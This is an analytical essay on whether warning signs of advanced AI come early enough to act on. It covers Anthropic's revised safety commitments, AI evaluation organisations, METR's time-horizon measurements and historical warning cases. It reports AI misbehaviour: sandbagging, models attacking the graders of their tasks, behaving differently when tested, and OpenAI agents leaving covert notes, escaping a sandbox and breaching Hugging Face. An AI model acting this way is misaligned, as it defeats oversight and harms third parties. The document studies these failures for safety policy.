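Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is probably greatest, or if Anthropic can't tell how close or how careful its competitors are. Karnofsky's 2024 paper had suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a developer without them was about to overtake it. Under that clause, a company's promise holds until it can point to such a developer, whereas Anthropic's promises apply only once it has good evidence about all its competitors. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so Anthropic's promises might never apply.

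Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April, it clarified that it might also pause in situations these promises don't cover, and it gave the power to demand an outside review to a trust that helps oversee the company. In July, it clarified that AI speeding up research would not cross the research threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, discussed whether Anthropic had broken its word. He also reported that Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original promises, argued for the change. Karnofsky now thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers goals a company aspires to meet. This is awkward for anyone who relies on his 2024 paper, though he warned in it that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing in the long run.

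### Promises that change when they begin to bind

Anthropic had loosened its policy before February 2026. In October 2024, it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would lead to more testing, and no longer automatically to stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it first put its third level of safeguards into force, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. The company gave reasons for both changes, and they may have been good ones. But anyone who relies on a promise has to expect revisions at about the time it becomes hard to keep.

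Defenders can reply that nobody could have written good rules for these models in 2023. Karnofsky described the early commitments as experiments and expected many of the tests and safeguards to look badly designed within a year or two. A company that could never revise its rules would have to follow bad ones, or would promise very little. This is a good argument for allowing changes, but not for letting them take effect at once. Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it comes into force. A year's notice, with models already in training kept under the old rules, would let the company learn from experience without escaping a promise that had just become inconvenient.

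They can also say that the commitments worked while they lasted. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Softer goals may have some of the same effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards almost three months early, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

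A company may also slow down without having promised to. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had held back new models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the postponement a precaution and not a response to any particular risk. This suggests that the company remained concerned about safety after its pledge ended. But watchers elsewhere can plan little around a decision that depends on the judgement of one company's management.

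Promises by separate companies are also less reliable together than individually. Suppose five developers could each build a dangerous model, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping its promise. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is only about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33). With escape clauses the decisions aren't independent, because the first developer to break its promise releases the others. A commitment that reliably shortens A inside one company may therefore do much less worldwide.

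### Signs that fail

A promise to respond doesn't help if it is tied to the wrong sign, even if everyone keeps it. A model can become dangerous in a way that nobody has listed, and no test will detect it. Karnofsky replies that some protections are useful against many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of. Strong security for model weights is the obvious example.

A developer or a model can also keep a sign from appearing. A developer that would lose money if its model crossed a threshold has a reason not to look hard for the dangerous ability, so Karnofsky wants skilled researchers to get the best performance they can out of a model before anyone calls it safe. The model might also do badly on purpose, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. If testers can't prevent it, OpenAI will assume that the model is as capable as it plausibly could be.

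Both companies responded to unclear results by tightening safeguards once they could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. This seems the best answer to vague signs, because the developer has to show that a model is safe, so the watchers don't have to prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty was reason enough to protect its models, but a weak argument for asking competitors and governments to do the same.

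### Whether laws would bind better

A law could bind every developer in a country at once, and a company can't change it on its own. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as early results of the voluntary frameworks. It says they require leading developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing the plans makes it easier for outsiders to see when a company changes them, but this requirement is much weaker than a law that requires a specified action when a test gives a specified result.

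In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for stronger laws. According to Scripps News, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or other outside bodies, and for risk assessments that also cover the models companies use internally. Outside testing would address the weakest part of the present commitments, which is that the company that stands to lose money is the only one to decide whether the sign has appeared.

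National laws don't bind developers abroad, so *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for the most powerful countries to sign an if-then commitment together. It argues that they would then have an interest in checking on one another. One critic asked how they would do this, and objected that the plan amounts to racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. A buffer would help by making countries stop while the danger was still some way off. But a wider buffer means acting on weaker evidence and giving up more of AI's benefits, so governments would probably find it harder to agree on.

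## Whether signs of advanced AI came early enough to use

Hanson expected a few watchers to see AGI coming well before it arrived. Small organisations have now tracked AI closely for several years, which makes part of that claim testable. By November 2026 the watchers had plenty to report but still disagreed about how near AGI was.

### Who is watching

Four organisations do much of the tracking whose results reach the public.

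METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own and whether their developers might lose control of them. In November 2026, METR listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, besides its leaders and policy staff. Its 2025 budget was $8.2 million, according to Impala's database entry *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. METR will probably grow quickly, because it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to AI Engineer's directory page *AI evaluation and safety research*.

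Epoch AI, also a nonprofit, collects data on AI models, computer chips and data centres, some of it from satellite images. Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and spending of $5 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026, more than four times what the organisation spent in 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, but doesn't state the period the money covers. AISI itself claims more than 100 technical staff, so its total headcount is probably higher.

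Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the think tank IFP calls the US government's main hub for tracking advanced AI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million, with $28 million requested for next year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for this year because it includes half of a two-year loan. It also reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff. These ratios imply about $90 million a year for AISI and about 30 people at CAISI.

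| Organisation | Staff | Yearly money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | at least 32 | $8 million (2025) | Abilities of AI systems, their behaviour, and whether developers can monitor them |
| Epoch AI | 21 | $5 million (2025) | Trends in AI and its inputs |
| UK AISI | 100 or more | about $90 million (implied) | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| CAISI | about 30 (implied) | $15 million | Testing models, standards |

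Together they have about 180 people and $120 million a year, three-quarters of it British. Many of these people don't track how near AGI is. AISI staff, for instance, spend weeks tricking chatbots into explaining how to make anthrax, so that companies can repair the safeguards. If all of Epoch's staff, half of METR's technical staff and a quarter of the staff at the two government bodies track progress toward AGI, the total is about 65 people. These shares are guesses, but the true number is probably between 40 and 100.

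The count leaves out testers inside AI companies, institutes in other countries, and forecasters such as those at the Forecasting Research Institute. It is still within the range of a dozen to 100 people that Hanson suggested in 2019, so the experience of the organisations counted is a reasonable test of what a tracking effort of that size can detect.

### How METR measures progress

METR's best-known indicator is the time horizon. METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

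**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).**

Here *b* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent. With a horizon of 16 hours and *b* = 1, a model would succeed at 94 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may finish such a task in minutes.

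| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, on a newer set of tasks |

The GPT-4 figure comes from METR (2026), and the Opus 4.6 and Mythos figures are in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and corrected that figure in March. The last row is less certain because it comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from another outlet, The Information.

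Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about two hundredfold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. METR's original data for 2019 to 2025 showed it doubling about every seven months. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the newest figures.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used for Mythos, because few of those tasks are too long for the best models to solve. If a model solves most of even the longest tasks, the point where the fitted success curve falls to 50 percent lies beyond them and depends largely on the curve's assumed shape. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It could therefore tell that Mythos was better than earlier models, but not by how much.

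The assumed relationship between task length and difficulty also matters for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to five hours would require a much larger one. Some of the early growth since GPT-4 was easier to achieve than it looks. The growth from five hours to 12 isn't affected, because difficulty rises fairly evenly in that range.

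Hanson was largely right that progress would come in many steps that watchers could measure. But he took small steps as a reason to expect a long wait, and the steps came quickly. Watchers can follow a smooth curve of progress, but they can't tell from it how high it has to go before AI can do the full range of human mental work.

### A sign from inside Anthropic

The most discussed sign so far is that AI may be speeding up AI research. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, AI capabilities could end up growing explosively, a scenario known as "foom". According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how far this had gone. They finished on 29 October 2026 and published their findings a week later.

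They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated overall that the company was improving its models about twice as fast, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible.

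METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure very uncertain too. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Staff mostly used the models as assistants and still directed the research themselves. In informal polls, employees thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this very little weight. People answered quickly, and one person's faster work may not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

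METR gave several reasons the result might mislead. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. However, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had no confidence in this conclusion.

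These dates roughly indicate the recognition delay, D. METR measured the acceleration from October 2025 and reported it in November 2026, about 13 months later. Anthropic had published lower estimates a few weeks earlier. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since nobody can detect a change of pace from one new model. Secrecy also contributed, because METR's figure depends on models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

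Watchers can be much faster when they have access and a test ready. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and AISI published its findings on the model's hacking abilities six days later. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment, published in May, of AI systems inside four large companies. METR concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from an investigation. It expected unauthorised running to become a more serious danger within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

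Only a few people produced each of these findings. Eleven people contributed to METR's November update on AI abilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This supports Hanson's view that a small group can detect important signs. It also suggests that giving the current watchers earlier access would have shortened D more than doubling their number would have.

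### How forecasts compare with events

Nobody can yet judge Hanson's estimate that AGI is a century or more away, since AGI has not arrived. The same is true of the 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2061. Christiano gave a 15 percent chance of human labour becoming obsolete within ten years, an estimate Hanson called extreme in 2019, and even that period has not ended.

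But some of the evidence Hanson relied on has changed. He told AI Impacts that he would be very surprised if anyone with broad experience of AI said "We're almost there." In November 2026 Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called that forecast an outlier even among people who worry about AI, most of whom expected such dangers to be a few years away. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Experts are still divided, but Hanson can no longer cite their agreement that AGI is far off.

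Shorter-term forecasts have been tested more, and recent ones about time horizons have mostly been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* started from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80 percent chance that the horizon would be below 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon really is about a work week, it is near the top of the forecast's range, but METR measured it on new tasks, so the comparison is loose.

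A year earlier, the error was in the opposite direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) said he had seen fairly good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. It did not, and he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than in the past. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR, where Greenblatt now works, estimated a speedup of about two times for Anthropic.

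The *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, did well on one measure and badly on another. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration at Anthropic came several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that in the scenario, AI could by now complete software tasks that take several months, far beyond a work week. Kokotajlo has moved his dates in both directions. Early in 2026, his median forecast for AI matching top experts was 2030, but in November he wrote that the rapid acceleration would come in 2027 "after all".

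Forecasts are hard for others to use when forecasters keep changing their estimates. If a government started a five-year programme each time a respected forecaster shortened his estimate and stopped it each time he lengthened it, the government might never finish one. Watchers would do better to report a range of dates and say which observation would change that range.

### Evidence that AGI may still be far off

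Naam, a technology writer, thinks time horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI systems complete tasks that their own researchers give them. Naam calculates that OpenAI's systems reach 80 percent success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that take about 9 minutes. He estimates that projections from METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

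METR had expected some gap. It bases its human times on generally skilled programmers, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference would still leave the projections three or four times too high. The numbers aren't exact, because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Researchers may also give an AI harder work as it improves, which would keep its success rate down even if it became much more useful.

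If real work improved as fast as the test results, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about 18 months, or five doublings at 3.6 months each. That would hardly justify waiting decades. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. Five months of data from one company can't show that this will continue, but if it does, the gap will widen each year and the time horizon will be a poor guide to when AI can replace researchers.

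Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. Both claims could be true, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. But if inputs explain most of the change, the self-reinforcing loop is weaker than METR's 80 percent suggests.

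AI also remains weak at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train AI intensively on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a good research direction is harder because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

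In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord gave Wiblin similar reasons for thinking that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. If progress mostly requires many small improvements to present methods, he thinks AI might soon make them itself. But progress might instead require rare new ideas, such as the original idea of learning with artificial neural networks, and AI has not yet shown that it can produce those. He also compared a future superintelligence trained in a data centre to a brilliant new graduate who lacks the experience to run a large company. He guessed that gaining such experience might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

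Such a delay would make job automation, Hanson's preferred indicator, an even later warning. Repeating Hanson's analysis of 800 occupations with current ratings would show whether the old pattern still holds. So far, the most detailed evidence about automation concerns AI researchers, and it is mixed. Anthropic's staff get a lot of help from AI, but the systems at OpenAI and Google reliably complete only short tasks without help.

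### How long the warning might be

The length of the warning, W, depends on when AGI arrives and which event counts as the first sign. The table shows the approximate number of years from each of three possible signs to each of three dates for AGI. The dates are 2027, which the most alarmed forecasters now fear, 2030, and 2038, Ord's median for transformative AI.

| First sign | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2038 |
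|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's victory (2016) | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| METR's report on Anthropic (2026) | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Someone who took AlphaGo as a sign has had a long warning whichever of these dates for AGI is right, but someone who waited for outside researchers to measure AI speeding up its own development may have one year left. A five-year response, including delays, would then be too late for AGI in 2027 or even 2030.

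However, accepting earlier signs increases the risk of false alarms. Hanson told AI Impacts that people had been excited about AI in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and again in the 1990s, and had pointed to impressive demonstrations each time. A watcher who treated every demonstration as a sign would have raised several false alarms before AlphaGo. GPT-4 was better evidence than most earlier demonstrations because one system could write, program and answer questions on thousands of subjects, but in 2023 a sensible person could still have seen it as another impressive product.

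The table also uses AGI's arrival as the deadline. If, as Byrnes argued, people have to choose a safer kind of AI some years before that, every figure is too high by that many years.

### Where the tests stop working

METR's problem with long tasks will return as AI improves. To time three people on each of 30 tasks that take a work week, METR would have to pay for 90 weeks of skilled work, or nearly two years of one person's time. If horizons double every four months, testing the best models may require tasks four times as long eight months later. More staff would help, because many people can design and try out tasks at the same time.

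Other tests have become too easy even faster. In 2025 Epoch built FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By January 2026, AI models had together solved 17 of the 48 private problems. By September, according to the outlet QbitAI, Epoch considered the set too easy to distinguish the best models. Epoch has moved on to problems that no mathematician has solved, but watchers can't use those to compare an AI with a person who can do the task.

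A high score may also be misleading. METR found that the AI had cheated in some attempts at long tasks that appeared successful, for instance by attacking the program that graded its work. Researchers therefore have to read records of what the AI did, which takes much longer than counting correct answers.

A model that recognises a test creates a different problem, because it may hide an ability or behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI is studying whether models do this. If they do, a reassuring result is weak evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in a hundred ordinary tasks. If it couldn't tell tests from real work, 300 tests would have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, the chance would fall to 26 percent.

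METR gave little weight to artificial tests of how models tend to behave and looked mainly at incidents in real use. It could also read much of the models' reasoning, since the most advanced ones still had to work through difficult problems in ordinary language. This probably makes hidden intentions easier to find for now, but watchers would lose that advantage if companies built models whose reasoning people can't read.

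Even watchers who find a sign may be unable to show it to others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the study, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help competitors speed up their research, which may well be true. In June, the US government also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion about Anthropic, but they have to trust a few researchers who saw the data and weren't sure how to interpret it.

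## Whether others act when a few watchers report a threat

Even watchers who can publish all their evidence need other people to act, and some of the warning time passes while those people decide. Four cases give some idea of how long this decision delay, A, can last: the ozone hole, asteroids, COVID-19, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

A decision to act often has no single date, because a government can set a goal without funding it and a company can stop work one week and resume it the next. Two dates are useful in each case. The first is when somebody made a real sacrifice because of the report, and the second is when a law or treaty forced unwilling parties to do the same.

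### The ozone hole

Scientists were watching the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light, partly because a theory predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage it. CFCs were then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, argued that CFCs would drift upwards unchanged until ultraviolet light broke them apart, releasing chlorine atoms. Each atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions leave the chlorine free to start again. CFCs last for decades in the air, so the damage would continue long after people stopped making them.

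Some governments acted on the theory alone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone.

The clearest sign came from Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone from the ground at its Halley station since 1957. Farman suspected the ageing instrument and sent out a new one, which gave the same low readings. He was reportedly troubled that NASA, which had a satellite overhead, had announced nothing. In May 1985 the three reported in *Nature* that October ozone over Halley had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. In hindsight, the decline is visible from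 the late 1970s, so the recognition delay, D, was about six years.

The satellite, Nimbus 7, had recorded the loss. Its software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as probably wrong but kept them, although a popular version of the story says it threw them away. (Dobson units measure the total ozone overhead, and about 300 is normal.) In 1984, NASA's team noticed a surge in marked readings and compared them with data from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone. No one discovered until later that the ground instrument's readings were the faulty ones. The team was due to present its findings at a conference in August 1985, three months after the British paper came out. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, had presented low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but he had only about a year of data and few people took notice.

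At least three groups had measurements showing the drop in ozone, and the one with the oldest equipment was the first to report it convincingly. Its record went back nearly thirty years, which made the drop hard to dismiss as a bad season. The theory had predicted a gradual worldwide loss, and nobody had told the groups to expect a hole over Antarctica.

In September 1987, 28 months after the British paper, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The paper probably made a strong treaty easier to agree, but the treaty was based on the 1974 theory, so A was 13 years rather than 28 months. Governments had already signed a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the paper appeared, and had planned further talks. The negotiators in Montreal also set the hole aside because nobody had yet proved what caused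 it. The aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came in the same weeks as the signing.

In February 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of its promise. Its chief executive replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a large scientific panel reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. This is a fairly encouraging precedent for if-then commitments, though the company first denied that the condition had been met. The treaty was also already going to shrink its market for CFCs, and DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

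### Asteroids

Asteroid watchers had to persuade governments to pay for the search. In 1992, a NASA workshop led by the astronomer David Morrison recommended a search with six dedicated telescopes. Morrison used to say that fewer people were looking for dangerous asteroids than worked in a single McDonald's. In 1994, astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and in 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It reached the goal two or three years late.

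In 2005 Congress gave NASA a harder goal, which was to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. An asteroid that size could devastate a region. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it didn't have the money to start such a programme. Its inspector general reported in *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) that annual spending had risen from $4 million to $40 million in five years, but that one executive was managing the whole effort and searchers had found only about 10 percent of these asteroids. By 2025 they had found somewhat less than half. NASA expects to launch NEO Surveyor, a space telescope built for the search, by 2028. The telescope should bring the share found to 90 percent some years after that.

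The 2005 goal had the force of law, but the main instrument still took well over a decade to get steady funding. Anyone who dates A from when a law passes would therefore count this as a quick success.

The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 went much better. A survey telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024. It was roughly 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, and might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By 27 January 2025 the estimated chance of impact had passed 1 percent, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, must issue a formal notice. It issued one two days later. The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004 percent by 24 February.

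A rise and sudden collapse of this kind is normal. When astronomers have only a few observations, they know that the asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere within a long stretch of space. If Earth lies within that stretch, the chance of impact is very roughly

**P = width of Earth / length of the stretch.**

If the stretch of space where the asteroid might pass is 100 Earths long and includes Earth, the chance of impact is 1 percent. When more observations shorten the stretch to 33 Earths, the chance rises to 3 percent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. If further observations then leave Earth outside the stretch, the chance drops to almost zero. Astronomers explained this publicly while the chance was still rising, which probably made it easier for people to accept the later drop.

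The responders acted quickly partly because they had agreed on the thresholds years earlier, and partly because nothing they had to do was expensive. Observatories rescheduled telescope time, including a few hours on the James Webb Space Telescope. The international group that would advise on a deflection mission met in early February and decided to wait for better data. But the asteroid was about to disappear from view until 2028. If the chance of impact had stayed at 3 percent, governments would have had to choose between paying for a mission that was probably unnecessary and waiting until only about four and a half years were left before the possible impact.

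### COVID-19

The first international alert about COVID-19 also came from a small group. ProMED is an email service on which a few dozen mostly part-time editors circulate reports of outbreaks. On 30 December 2019 it passed on a leaked notice from the health authorities in Wuhan about patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The World Health Organization (WHO) picked up the news the next day from ProMED and the city's website, and Taiwan wrote to the WHO to ask about it. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed the cluster a few days earlier. The police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, on 3 January for warning his colleagues.

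The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. On 30 January, the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest level of alarm at the time. Outside China, it then knew of fewer than 100 cases, in 18 countries, and no deaths. The declaration came with non-binding advice to governments.

Governments used the weeks around it very differently:

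- Taiwan began boarding planes from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December and opened an emergency command centre on 20 January.
- South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January and approved a first test on 4 February.
- The United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China from early February, but its disease-control agency sent out faulty test kits, and laboratories could not test widely until the end of the month.
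- Britain ordered its lockdown on 23 March, 84 days after the ProMED alert.

In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021) criticised the many countries that chose to "wait and see" and called February 2020 a lost month. In 2025, Britain's official inquiry also called it a lost month, and cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Infections doubled roughly every three and a half days in March 2020, so a week's delay meant about four times as many people to treat or isolate.

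All these governments received the same alert, so its quality can't explain the differences. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, and South Korea had an outbreak of MERS in 2015, diseases caused by related viruses. Both countries had since rewritten their laws and rehearsed their responses. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, though as an island it could control its borders more easily than most countries. Preparation seems to have had a large effect on A here, but it followed an earlier disaster, and nobody has that experience of a threat that has never occurred.

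Countries lost most of their time after the alarm. More watchers would have shortened D by a few days at most, while greater openness in Wuhan might have saved more.

### How OpenAI missed its own agents

The Hugging Face case has two groups of watchers, one at each company, and neither company has said how many people were in its group. OpenAI has published unusually exact dates for what its people saw.

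OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that should have kept the models off the internet. The AI agents shared one internal service, a store of software packages. In May, agents that couldn't finish their tasks started leaving notes for one another in it, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time.

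On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test, saw that agents were using the package store to communicate and to move through the network, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew about, and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

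The condition for tracking applies even on this small scale. If 26 May counts as the first sign and 11 July as the deadline, W was 46 days. The response was to switch off a test, so R was perhaps a few hours. Yet OpenAI did not understand what had happened until 20 July, 55 days after the first sign. Staff recognised part of the problem within hours of the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but decided against the one step that would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

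The signs were probably easy to explain away because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were. A team had seen the messages in May, so part of the problem was that the news did not reach those leaders.

Hugging Face was faster. Its automated monitoring, which uses AI to sort real alarms from noise, flagged the intrusion within days. On 16 July, the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company said it had told the police but didn't know whose model was responsible. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the safety filters blocked them because the material looked like an attack, so they had to use an openly available model instead.

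On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alarms went off again on 19 July. Each company had only part of the evidence until the next day, when they compared the passwords and access codes they had found and realised that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

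METR later estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, which include missing records and the use of AI to read the rest. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", but the article reports that Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that was breached, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero.

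### What the companies did

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. In August it held back its larger training runs and the release of Astra, and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

The company also changed the rule that had failed on 27 June. When monitoring raises one of the most severe alarms, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, they should pause the work. In June, the same doubt led to the test continuing. OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though it's easier to catch an incident one has already studied.

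The new arrangements faced a harder test on 20 September, when another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out, and it closed the several they found.

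California's lawsuit gives a less flattering account of the same day. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state alleges OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before anyone intervened. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

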